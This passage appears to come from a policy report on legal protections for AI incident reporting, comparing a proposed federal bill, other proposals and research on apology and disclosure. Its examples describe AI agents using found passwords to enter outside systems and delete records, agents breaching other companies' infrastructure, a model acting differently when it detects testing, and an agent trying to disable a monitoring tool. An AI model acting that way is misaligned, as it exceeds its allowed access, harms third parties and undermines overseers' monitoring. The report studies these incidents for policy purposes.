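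The fines are large enough to affect the decision to report. The Secretary could impose up to $2 million for each day that a violation continues. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a 20% chance of discovery expects to lose $4 million by concealing the deletion. If the deletion were discovered 30 days after the reporting deadline, the maximum fine would be $60 million, which raises the expected cost of concealment to $16 million, more than the $9 million cost of full disclosure without legal protection. The actual fine would often be lower, because the Secretary must consider the gravity of the violation and any good-faith effort to comply.

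### How the bill would protect the report

The bill includes four of the five protections in some form. The report would be confidential and exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local records laws. Sending it to the government would not waive any privilege the developer already had, including attorney-client privilege and trade secret protection. Nobody could demand the report in discovery or use it as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case. No federal, state or local government could use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

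Most of these terms resemble the protections in the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. They are stronger in one respect than the privilege for patient safety reports. That privilege lets a judge release protected material in some criminal cases, and Moran's bill has no such exception.

The ban on using the information "to regulate" may go too far. Suppose thirty developers report that their agents have picked up passwords left exposed. The obvious response is a rule about where developers may store passwords, but that rule would regulate the companies that filed the reports. The bill does let agencies use reports to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and the Secretary could argue that the password rule does this. A developer's lawyers would argue that the exception covers emergencies, not rulemaking. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act addresses this problem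 by letting agencies use shared information when they write cybersecurity rules.

The protections also come with few conditions. The bill allows the government to use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, so a developer that files eight months late or leaves out the password could be fined. But unlike a typical safe harbor, the bill does not expressly remove protection from late or misleading reports.

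The bill does not provide the fifth protection, liability immunity, because it leaves intact any liability that someone can prove from "information obtained independently of the report". The effect of this exception depends on which documents count as independent.

### One deletion in three documents

Suppose the agent deletes the shipping records on a Monday. On Tuesday an engineer notices the strange connection and writes in the team's log that the agent "used an old password to get into an outside database", and that this is the second stray password it has used that month. On Friday the developer's compliance staff send the Commerce Department a report with the same facts and a suspected cause. Three weeks later, a group of engineers finishes an internal review. They explain that the agent treats any password it finds as permission to use it, and they recommend a fix.

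The freight company sues the developer and asks for everything.

| What the freight company wants | Can it get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic record of the agent's commands | Yes | It existed before the report |
| The engineer's log | Yes | The engineer wrote it as part of the job, not for the report |
| The engineer's testimony | Yes | The engineer knows the facts independently of the report |
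| The report to the Commerce Department | No | The bill bars discovery and use in court |
| Drafts of the report | No | The developer created them only to prepare the report |
| The internal review | Probably | The developer also wrote it to fix the agent |

The internal review is the hardest case. The bill protects material that a developer creates "for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting" a report. A review that engineers also use to repair the product has a second purpose, so the freight company could probably obtain it unless lawyers commissioned it and a court found it privileged.

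The *BayCare* ruling lets hospitals use protected analysis for their own safety work, but an AI developer that did the same would lose protection under Moran's bill. The developer's lawyers might respond by having one group write a document solely for the government, and by keeping the engineers' review short or running it themselves. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods described this pattern in investigations of data breaches.

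The engineer's log records the most damaging fact in this example, that the agent had used a stray password before, so the freight company can prove it without the report. A cautious company could therefore make the protection more valuable by telling engineers to log less, which would leave less for anyone to learn from.

Two gaps in the bill's wording could still expose the report. The bar on evidence and discovery covers proceedings "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". If the freight company instead sued the customer that had given the agent its task, the bar would not clearly apply, and the freight company could try to subpoena the report from the developer. The bill also doesn't override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois or protect reports that developers file under them, so when an incident qualifies under both federal and state law,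 a plaintiff could ask for the state report instead.

### How the freight company would find out

Everything in the table depends on the freight company knowing whom to sue. In the original example, the company blames its own software update. Even if the developer sent the Commerce Department a complete and honest report within seven days, the freight company might never learn what had happened.

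Moran's bill does not require the developer or the Secretary to notify people harmed by an incident. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about some reports, within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing. The bill does not expressly limit what those ten may say publicly, so some incidents might become public through them. Otherwise, those harmed would have to rely on their own investigators, a whistleblower, a journalist, or a developer that chooses to tell them.

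An agency could also warn the freight company, because the bill lets the government use reports to reduce risks to public safety. Suppose the warning leads the freight company to sue and demand the engineer's log. The log existed before the report, which suggests that it is independent. But the freight company would not have known to ask for it without the report, so the developer could argue that the log is not information "obtained independently". American criminal law has two rules for witnesses who must testify against themselves. One bars only the testimony, and the other also bars evidence that investigators find by following it. The bill doesn't specify which approach it takes. The freight company has the stronger argument, because under the developer's reading a prompt report could make all the evidence unusable, and the exception seems meant to prevent such immunity.

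For a victim that never finds out what caused its loss, protecting a report has the same practical effect as granting immunity. If the freight company has a 20% chance of discovering the cause some other way, and would then receive $10 million, its expected payout is $2 million. A confidential report to the Commerce Department doesn't change that. By contrast, a hospital with a communication-and-resolution program tells the patient what happened, and the draft rules for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would require members to notify affected companies as soon as possible. Congress could add a similar duty to the bill, or make notifying the victim a condition of the protection.

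The bill also does little for other developers. It does not create a public database, provide for a summary of lessons, or require findings to be shared with the rest of the industry. The Secretary may share reports with other agencies, including law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

### Other proposals

The other proposals protect different things, and some use the term "safe harbor" without specifying which.

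Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products at work. If a radiologist relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the system's developer, provided the developer had published documents on the system's design, capabilities and known failures. Reckless developers would get no immunity. A freight company could still sue a developer if no licensed professional was involved.

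Moran's bill would protect reports of past incidents, while the RISE Act would reward developers for publishing a system's known weaknesses in advance. A radiologist could use the published information to decide when to distrust the system. But an injured patient would lose a claim against the developer even if nobody had concealed anything and the system was just bad.

The safe harbor proposed in the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* focuses on regulators. A company must fix the problem to qualify, which Moran's bill does not require. A company that did no auditing would get no protection for a problem it found by chance.

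GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage "candid, early reporting". As part of the same package, it recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. The data rules and better tracing would make incidents easier to detect and prove, which might offset the protection that safe harbors give developers. With reliable attribution, Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's agents itself, and the freight company might not need the developer's call. A pilot makes sense because the medical evidence gives little basis for predicting how AI companies would respond to safe harbors.

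An older proposal from IAPS would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which is closer to protecting the report than to excusing the harm. IAPS also suggested a financial incentive for a voluntary version, in which developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A developer with $10 million at stake, for example, would risk losing money if it didn't report a near miss, even one that nobody else could detect, but only if someone could later establish that it had failed to report.

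| Proposal | Type of protection | What the company must do | Could the freight company sue the developer over the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Confidentiality, a bar on discovery and evidence, limits on enforcement | Report within seven days | Yes |
| RISE Act | Liability immunity where licensed professionals use the product | Publish design documents and known failures | Yes, because no such professional was involved |
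| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Reduced penalties or immunity for violations | Audit, disclose promptly and correct | Yes, unless lawmakers extended the immunity to lawsuits |
| GovAI's pilot | A safe harbor whose terms governments would set | Report early and candidly | It depends on the terms |
| IAPS | Protection from liability that arises from reporting | Take part in the reporting system | Yes |

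Other members of Congress have focused on creating duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers serious incident reporting, as well as transparency, independent evaluation and risk management, according to the compliance software company RadarFirst. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents.

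In November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the SAFE exchange. According to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, the act would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. It would also set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. Johnson mentions no protection for what companies send through those channels.

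The same article reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to make companies report serious incidents to federal regulators. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before adding any, and warned that a rule that takes Congress two or three years may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Moran's bill would let an agency update the list of reportable events, which is one way to address that concern.

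If Congress requires companies to report incidents but doesn't protect the reports, companies will have the same reason to keep them short as they do under state law. A bill that combines the requirement with protection might attract both parties, since Democrats at the hearing wanted more reporting and Republicans were wary of more regulation. But a party that has just promised investigations may not want to rule out using the reports in enforcement.

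### The task force's twelve months of flexibility

The White House could offer some protection sooner, because regulators don't need a new law to be lenient with companies that report incidents. In November 2026, President Trump's task force on AI recommended what this report calls enforcement relief. It said regulators should be more flexible, for at least 12 months, with companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this, based on a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

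Accounts differ on who would benefit. According to the CSIS newsletter, the recommendation concerns companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, instead describes relief for AI companies that disclose critical incidents, and calls this a reversal of the task force's October warning to developers. According to the summary of *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, the task force is encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

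In the freight case, the CSIS version would let the freight company report the intrusion without fearing that a regulator would punish it for leaving an old password active. The Emergent version would help the developer whose agent used the password.

The CSIS version is more convincing. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, relies on an administration spokesperson's statement about the November 12 meeting. The statement treats AI developers separately from critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies. It mentions progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and options for letting infrastructure providers come forward "without fear of legal consequences".

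The task force's reasoning also fits companies under attack. According to the CSIS newsletter, it argued that existing cybersecurity standards may be outdated because AI has made attacks harder to defend against. That is a reason to be lenient with a bank that met last year's standard and was still breached, but a poor one for leniency toward the company whose model broke in. Emergent's article is also unreliable on dates, since it says a meeting took place on November 14, a Saturday, but elsewhere places it on a Thursday.

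Still, the summary's wording doesn't exclude AI developers, and a developer can also be a victim. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have reported the compromise of its own infrastructure as an attack on itself. Whether the flexibility would then extend to the Hugging Face compromise would depend on the exact text, which the CSIS and Emergent accounts only paraphrase.

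Even on the broadest reading, the recommendation would give a developer little to rely on. Each agency would have to decide whether to follow it, and none could bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. It is also unclear what the 12 months would measure. If agencies promised only to withhold penalties for a year, a company that reported in the eleventh month could be penalized soon afterward, since investigations often take longer than that. The Federal Aviation Administration's waiver for pilots avoids this problem because it does not expire.

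### A cybersecurity law that is about to expire

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats with one another and with the government, and it protects them from lawsuits over specified monitoring and sharing. These protections are temporary, which creates a risk. The Express Tribune explains that without the act, some defensive monitoring might violate wiretapping and surveillance laws.

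Congress has extended the Act only for short periods. According to EconoTimes, a law approved on September 2, 2026, set it to expire on December 11. As of early December, companies had about a week of guaranteed protection left.

The Act could already help with some AI incidents. The freight developer could send other companies a technical description of how its agent found and used the password, and the Act would probably protect it from being sued for sharing the description. The freight company could still sue over the deletion. Many other incidents fall outside the Act because they are not cybersecurity threats, such as a model giving a user dangerous advice about a pathogen, or behaving well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested.

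Even so, a lapse would matter to AI developers because it would show how quickly such protections can end. Developers could reasonably ask whether an incident report would still be protected when a lawsuit reached trial, perhaps three years after the report. Congress could reassure them by specifying that reports stay protected permanently, even if the law protecting them expires.

### Whether protecting a report is a liability shield

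The strongest resistance to any legal protection for AI companies has come from within the administration. In an interview reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a liability shield. He complained that the companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to relieve them of liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

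Bessent's argument rests on AI companies' control over the risk. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and said of AI companies in general, "They can slow down any time they want to." If the government took over their liability, the companies would still profit from moving fast but would lose a reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), takes a similar view. It treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other duties.

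This is a good argument against immunity, but it does not apply in the same way to Moran's bill. If the freight company can prove its case from the engineer's log, the developer owes the same $10 million whether or not it filed a report, so it still has a reason to keep its agents away from other companies' databases. The bill lets the developer explain the failure to the government without also helping the plaintiff prove its case.

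A more careful version of Bessent's objection does apply. The administration wants to rely heavily on lawsuits under existing law to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that liability would work better than new rules. For liability to work, victims have to know that they are victims and be able to prove what went wrong. Both are less likely under a law that sends the best account of an incident only to the government than under open disclosure.

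The evidence is especially important because the law is unsettled. Eastland found few precedents on how careful developers must be or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found no clear answer under existing law. At the December hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, pointed to the people who "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", and argued that the law can hold companies responsible if those people were careless. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff would need to know who made each choice and what they had been told, and the developer holds most of that information.

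Moran's bill would not leave plaintiffs worse off if developers would otherwise have said nothing, because plaintiffs would have had no statement to use. But in 2026 some developers published detailed accounts of their failures. The bill would protect a report to the Commerce Department but not a public post with the same content, so a developer's lawyers could advise it to satisfy the law by filing the report and to publish nothing. The public might then learn less than it does now, even though the government would learn more.

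## How apology and disclosure affect trust

A developer that reports only to the government may avoid some lawsuits but lose people's trust. Trust is harder to study than litigation because it can mean several things. Suppose the developer calls the freight company the morning after the deletion. The freight company's manager might think the developer honest, sue for $10 million anyway, and never again give an AI agent access to the company's records. Most studies measure only one or two of these reactions: trust in whoever disclosed, willingness to settle or sue, or confidence in a whole institution or industry. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

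### A bicycle accident with three endings

Robbennolt (2003), in *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, asked 145 university staff members to imagine that a neighbor on a bicycle had hit them. In the scenario, the neighbor had been riding fast while reaching for a water bottle, and the participant needed surgery on a broken arm. All participants considered the same settlement offer, which covered out-of-pocket costs.

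In one version the rider did not apologize. In another the rider gave a partial apology, saying "I am so sorry that you were hurt" and wishing the victim a quick recovery. In a third the rider gave a full apology, adding that the accident was entirely the rider's fault.

| Apology | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure | Rider's moral character (1–5) | Rider will be careful in future (1–5) |
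|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% | 2.70 | 3.30 |
| Full | 73% | 14% | 14% | 3.86 | 4.18 |

The full apology clearly improved people's opinion of the rider. Its effect on settlement is less certain, because each of these groups had only about 20 people and the difference between 73% and 52% narrowly missed statistical significance. The partial apology did not improve people's opinion of the rider and mainly made them unsure about the offer.

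Robbennolt then ran a larger experiment with 361 people, varying the severity of the injury and how clearly the rider was at fault. The full apology again improved opinions of the rider, but this time apologies had no significant effect on whether people would settle. When the rider was clearly at fault, people expected a rider who gave a partial apology, offering only sympathy, to be less careful in future than one who said nothing, but when fault was unclear, they thought a partial apology was better than none.

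This finding is a problem for American apology laws, because most of them protect only expressions of sympathy. If the tumor was plain to see on the March scan, a doctor who says only "I'm so sorry you're going through this" gives the kind of apology that did worst in the experiment.

### Whether legal protection makes an apology worth less

Some participants also read that a neighbor who was a lawyer had explained the rules of evidence to them. In one version, the law kept the apology out of court, and in another, the victim could use it there. In both versions, the rider knew the rule before apologizing.

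In both experiments, people rated the protected apology as no less sincere or adequate than the unprotected one, and they were no less willing to settle. They had evidently noticed the rule, since they thought the unprotected apology was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. Robbennolt suggests that people tend to explain behavior by a person's character rather than the circumstances, so they take an apology as a sign that the person is sorry, even when the law has made apologizing safe.

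The result counts against Taft's and Varela's arguments that an apology loses its force once it carries no legal risk. But the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. Each participant also read about only one apology, so nobody could tell whether protection leads more insincere people to apologize, as Varela predicts.

Later work suggests that apologies may affect settlement amounts more than the decision to settle. In a study of more than 550 people, apologies generally reduced how much money people demanded, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. *Apologies and Settlement Levers* (Robbennolt, 2006) also found that apologies could make injured people more open to negotiation, though the wording and circumstances mattered.

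### People who imagine a medical error

*Study Reveals Complexities of Disclosing and Compensating for Medical Mistakes* (Mello, 2012) describes an experiment in which 2,112 American adults each read one of 16 stories about a medical error. In every story, a doctor and an administrator explained the error, took full responsibility and apologized. The hospital then offered no money, a waiver of medical bills, a limited payment for expenses, or full compensation.

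About 70% said they would probably accept the waiver, and 79% the limited payment. They were only about half as likely to accept full compensation, which required them to give up the right to sue. The more money the hospital offered, the more likely people were to think it had admitted the error out of self-interest, although the wording of the admission never changed. Mello therefore recommends keeping conversations about money separate from the apology and having the hospital and its insurer handle them, rather than doctors and nurses.

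According to a Commonwealth Fund summary, a strong majority of participants would probably change doctors because of the error, however the hospital resolved it. Many people would thus accept the hospital's money and still leave the doctor, and a hospital that counted only settlements would consider those cases successes.

The experiment couldn't show what the apology itself achieved, because every story included one. Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*. They took ten accounts of disappointing medical care from Reddit and rewrote each as if it had happened to the writer's mother or father. In some versions, they added a sentence in which the caregiver expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to repair the damage.

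In one experiment, 395 Americans rated how likely they would be to sue. In another, 720 chose from pairs of cases the one in which they would be more likely to sue. None of the three apologies made a significant difference overall in either experiment. People's answers depended instead on how serious they thought the physical and emotional harm was. An apology did seem to matter in one of the ten cases, a hospital's diagnostic error that caused permanent damage, but one result in ten could easily be chance.

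Arbel-Groissman and colleagues acknowledge that a single written sentence is a weak substitute for a doctor's apology in person. People who have sued also describe apologies as more important. In a 1994 survey that Robbennolt cites, 37% of patients and relatives taking legal action said they would not have sued if they had received a full explanation and an apology. But they were guessing what they would have done, and an explanation alone might have satisfied some of them.

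The 2025 study did not measure trust, so it does not contradict the finding that full apologies improve people's opinion of the person apologizing. That study and the larger bicycle experiment together suggest that an apology changes people's opinion of the apologizer more reliably than it changes whether they sue.

### Patients who went through a hospital program

Jennifer Schulz Moore and colleagues interviewed 27 patients, three relatives and ten staff members at three American hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs, according to Medical Xpress' *Injured patients want more info on safety improvement efforts* (2017). AJMC's *Study Finds Patients Satisfied With Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (2017) reports that 18 of the 30 patients and relatives had a positive experience overall and continued to use the hospital. Only two thought the program was unfair.

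Patients most wanted the hospital to listen. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… … Jennifer Schulz Moore, LLB, MA, PhD* (2019), Moore recalls a patient who wanted to explain that she could no longer do her housework, while her doctor kept returning to clinical matters. Patients also wanted the doctor in charge of their care to be in the room, and they preferred an apology that admitted fault to "sorry that this happened to you". Some clinicians treated the apology as an item on a checklist, and one was puzzled that a patient was still crying after hearing it.

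Several hospital practices made disclosure feel like a legal maneuver. Nineteen of the 30 patients and relatives said contact from risk managers made them suspicious of the hospital's intentions. At Erlanger, the Tennessee hospital whose program had good litigation results, risk managers lead the first meeting. Some patients had to ask for compensation themselves, although staff said their approach was to make offers without waiting for a demand. Moore also told Relias Media that hospitals were often adversarial in the compensation talks.

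The person's manner seems to matter as well as their job title. One patient praised a claims agent who visited him at home soon after the injury, said how terrible she felt about it, and asked what he needed financially.

Moore was surprised to find that lawyers could help restore trust. Of the 40 people interviewed, 35 said including the patient's lawyer was very helpful. A patient who doubts the hospital's offer can ask the lawyer whether it is fair, and is more likely to believe the answer because the lawyer doesn't work for the hospital.

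Unlike the experiments, these interviews were about real injuries, but they included only 30 patients and relatives, at hospitals that had chosen to run a program. Patients who had given up on the hospital may also have been less willing to take part.

A national policy in Ireland has encouraged hospitals to disclose errors since 2013. For *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process*, De Brún, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) interviewed six patients and relatives, five health professionals and five patient advocates there. The advocates said that staff avoided the official term "open disclosure" and invited families to a "debrief" or a "family meeting" instead, so families sometimes couldn't tell whether the hospital was disclosing an error.

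One woman said she completely trusted the staff member who had immediately admitted a mistake in her daughter's care, and she brought her daughter back to him. Another patient had to take legal action to get an apology. She said she no longer trusted the health system and asked for all her records whenever she had a test. The hospitals' responses can't explain the whole difference in trust, because the daughter had come to little harm and the other patient had suffered serious harm.

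### Companies that disclose first

When a person or company reveals its own failure before anyone else does, researchers call it *stealing thunder*. In many experiments, people judge those who do this more favorably than those whose failures a third party exposes.

How much a company benefits from disclosure may depend on its reputation. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) gave 273 Dutch participants different versions of a story about a company in crisis. When the company had a good reputation beforehand, disclosing the crisis first increased people's trust in it and their willingness to buy from it. *How to tell the crisis* (2025) studied companies that voluntarily disclosed legal violations. The effects on people's attitudes and willingness to invest depended on each company's record of social responsibility. Disclosure produced these effects by changing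 how serious the crisis seemed and how angry it made people.

Trust also depends on how people see the company's motives. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), disclosing first was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. This fits the experience of the patients who became suspicious when a risk manager called.

Companies often delay disclosure because they don't yet know all the facts. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) tested two explanations that a confession could include even at that stage. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Across six experiments, people found a confession more trustworthy and credible if it also explained why the person was coming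 forward or how they had discovered the problem, even though neither explanation revealed anything more about the wrongdoing.

The freight developer could do the same on the first morning by explaining how its staff found the deletion and why they were calling. But the confessions in these experiments came from individuals, such as politicians and doctors, and people may judge companies differently.

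Experiments on stealing thunder compare self-disclosure with exposure by someone else, not with the information staying secret. They therefore support disclosing an incident that a journalist is about to report, but they can't show that a company gains trust by revealing a near miss that nobody would otherwise discover.

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI developer. Press coverage of the 2026 incidents reported criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic from police, politicians and regulators, but that doesn't show whether customers or the public trusted the companies more or less after the disclosures.

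### Whether confidential reports reduce public trust

One objection to confidential reporting is that if only officials can read the reports, the public learns nothing and may assume that companies are hiding something worse. Supporters can reply that most people don't need to read each report if they can see that someone has fixed the problem. Los Angeles International Airport could change a painted "X" on its pavement after a confidential report without anyone learning who had filed it.

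The hospital interviews partly support this reply, because many patients cared about prevention. One family who had lost a child cared more about safety improvements than about the apology. But 24 of the 30 patients and relatives said they had received no information about safety changes, although staff said they had provided it. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, a review of how hospitals respond to such incidents, also found that patients often did not hear about changes. Hospitals may be missing a chance to earn trust by telling patients about safety improvements they have already made.

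But patients also wanted to know what had happened to them, which they could not learn from a safety improvement. One Irish patient said that her hospital had promised her information and then withheld it, which made her trust the hospital less. The freight company might react the same way if it learned that a government office had held a full account of the deletion for a year without sharing it, even if it also learned that agents no longer use stray passwords.

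Visible corrections are more likely to satisfy people whom the incident did not affect, but the resulting trust may not go to the company that reported it. Suppose a regulator announces that several unnamed developers have stopped their agents from using passwords the agents find. A customer might become more confident in AI agents generally, or in the regulator, but could not tell which developers had reported, so those developers would get no more credit than ones that had hidden their failures.

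People also need reason to believe that the correction happened. Unlike a pilot who can see a painted "X", customers can't see whether a developer has changed what its agents may do with a password. Someone independent would have to check, much as patients' lawyers checked whether the hospital's offer was fair.

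## How far the evidence applies to AI companies

No study has yet tested a disclosure protection on AI companies, so any forecast has to rely on evidence from doctors, hospitals, pilots and other industries. Like AI developers, hospitals hold most of the records that explain a failure, but the two face different risks when they disclose one. Some of these differences would make a protection less effective for AI companies than in medicine, and others would make it more effective.

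### Five differences from medicine

After states passed apology laws, more claims against non-surgeons became lawsuits, perhaps because those patients had known least about what went wrong. The freight company in the earlier example would learn more from the developer's call than most patients learn from an apology, because patients usually know who treated them, while the company doesn't know that an AI agent was ever in its database. An apology law for AI developers would therefore probably lead to more lawsuits too, many of them justified. The apology-law results are a poor guide to the AI Incident Reporting Act, however. A confidential report under that bill should lead to few lawsuits, because the official who reads it has no claim to bring.

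AI incidents are also harder for outsiders to detect. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators inspected them often. AI developers have no comparable inspectors, so the same protection should produce fewer reports from them. The main exception is an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim knows about the harm but not who caused it. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a confession is especially valuable in such cases because it ends the search for the culprit.

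Some AI incidents would be easier to settle than a medical injury. The freight company's loss is mostly money, which is simpler to value than pain or a shortened life, and a large developer could pay without waiting for an insurer. Other incidents would be much harder to settle, because one faulty model can harm thousands of people in different industries. Even in the freight case, the developer could blame the customer that assigned the task, or the freight company for leaving an old password active. The good results from communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs) therefore apply best to incidents with one or a few victims and a measurable loss.

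A doctor can apologize out of conscience, and a pilot can file a report without asking the airline. At an AI company, executives and lawyers would decide whether to disclose, and they would probably be less spontaneously candid and more attentive to what the law rewards. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential reporting system modeled on aviation's and also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 American railroads took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim add that one of aviation's other voluntary programs depends on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The thousands of reports that pilots file each month are therefore a poor guide to how well a system would work if it depends on companies choosing to join.

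Finally, AI developers have more to fear from rivals and investors than hospitals do. A hospital gains little by reading about a tumor that another hospital missed, but a developer's report might reveal how it trains its models or why its newest product is unreliable. Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage voluntary reports. These risks make confidentiality more valuable to an AI company than to a hospital, and public disclosure less likely.

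Rivals sometimes want the same information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies and professionals underreport even when the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting may work better for risks that everyone has an interest in fixing, or where there are safe harbors or other incentives. For example, if every developer's agents misuse passwords they come across, each developer gains from hearing how another solved the problem, but a developer who alone has the problem gains little from telling the others.

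### A disclosure program for an AI developer

A developer could start its own version of a CRP without a new law, as hospitals did. The timetable below shows how a CRP could handle the freight deletion, with deadlines similar to those at Erlanger, the Tennessee hospital.

| When | What the developer does | Hospital equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Monitoring software notices the agent using a password that nobody gave it. Staff stop the agent and save its logs. | A doctor or nurse reports an error |
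| Day 1 | Staff work out whose database the agent entered. | **None**: the hospital knows its patient |
| Day 1 | The developer tells the freight company what happened, which password to change and which records to restore from backups. | First meeting with the patient |
| Week 1 | Staff search every other customer's logs for the same behavior and call any other victims. | **None on this scale** |
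| Weeks 1–4 | Engineers and an outside reviewer establish the cause. | Review of the standard of care |
| By day 30 | The developer explains the cause and hands over the relevant logs. | Second meeting |
| By day 90 | The developer makes an offer. | Third meeting |
| By day 90 | The developer changes every copy of the agent, has an outsider test the change, and publishes the fix. | The hospital changes its own procedures. **None** for updating every copy |

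Finding the victim may be the hardest part of the first day. When Anthropic's models entered three organizations' systems, the company reached only two of them. The developer also has to protect its customer, because the logs needed to explain the deletion contain the customer's order list, so it would need a contract that lets it show the victim the relevant lines. A hospital rarely has this problem, because the records it discusses with a patient are mostly the patient's own.

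The search for other victims could make the program far more expensive. One radiologist's missed tumor doesn't cause other radiologists to miss tumors, but every copy of an AI agent may treat passwords it comes across the same way. If the developer found 14 more damaged companies, it might have to make 15 offers instead of one. It would be most tempted to stop searching when it was finding the most victims. However, the developer can correct every copy at once, while a hospital has to retrain its staff one by one.

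Fault is also harder to judge in AI than in medicine, which has an established standard of care. There are few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be, so a developer that judged its own fault could nearly always find a reason not to pay. It could avoid this by promising in advance to cover the direct damage whenever its agent enters an outside system without permission, regardless of who was careless. This would cost more than paying only for proven fault, but it would prevent the failure seen in the federal demonstration project, where hospitals often made no offer to patients injured by substandard care.

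Suppose the freight company has a 60% chance of winning $10 million in court, as in the earlier example, and each side would spend $1 million on lawyers. The freight company can expect to gain $5 million by suing, and the developer can expect to lose $7 million. An offer of $6 million leaves each of them $1 million better off on average. The freight company might still doubt the developer's account, so the developer could pay an engineer chosen by the freight company to check the logs.

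This calculation assumes that the freight company would otherwise sue. If the company instead kept blaming its own software update, the developer could save the whole $6 million by keeping quiet. Hospitals face the same temptation when patients never suspect an error, but a developer would face it more often. The developer would therefore need another reason to run the program, such as a legal duty to notify victims, customers who demand it, or a reputation for honesty it wants to keep.

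### When there is nobody to compensate

Now suppose the agent finds a password inside its own developer's network and uses it to try to switch off a monitoring tool, but the attempt fails because the password has expired. The developer can save the logs, find the cause and correct every copy of the agent as before, but there is no victim to call or make an offer to.

Without a victim, the program also loses most of the pressure that keeps a developer honest. In a hospital, a patient is waiting for an explanation, can challenge it, and may sue if she doesn't get one. When an AI incident has no victim, only the developer's staff know there is anything to explain, and they can postpone the review whenever a product launch is due. Sidhu and colleagues found that most official definitions of an AI incident leave out near misses, so the law often adds no pressure either.

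For near misses, a confidential system like aviation's is a better model than a hospital program. Wei and Heim report a consensus in the research literature that near-miss reports should carry no penalty, since nobody was hurt. But a promise not to punish gives a company little reason to report a near miss that it never expected anyone to discover.

A developer would have more reason to report incidents if it got something useful in return. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a government database that accepts anonymized reports and sends companies trend analysis and bulletins on good practice. According to Wei and Heim, access to information is one reason companies cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations. The government could share the most detailed findings only with developers that contribute, but small companies with nothing to report would then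 miss lessons they need.

### Whether protection makes developers careless

A company that pays less after an incident has less reason to prevent one. This is the most serious objection to legal protections for AI developers, because preventing an incident is better than getting even an excellent report about it.

Kaplow and Shavell answered a version of this objection in their 1994 article on self-reporting. Suppose the fine for an incident is $20 million and a developer that stays silent has a 20% chance of getting caught, so silence costs it $4 million on average. The regulator now offers a reduced fine of exactly $4 million to any developer that reports its incident.

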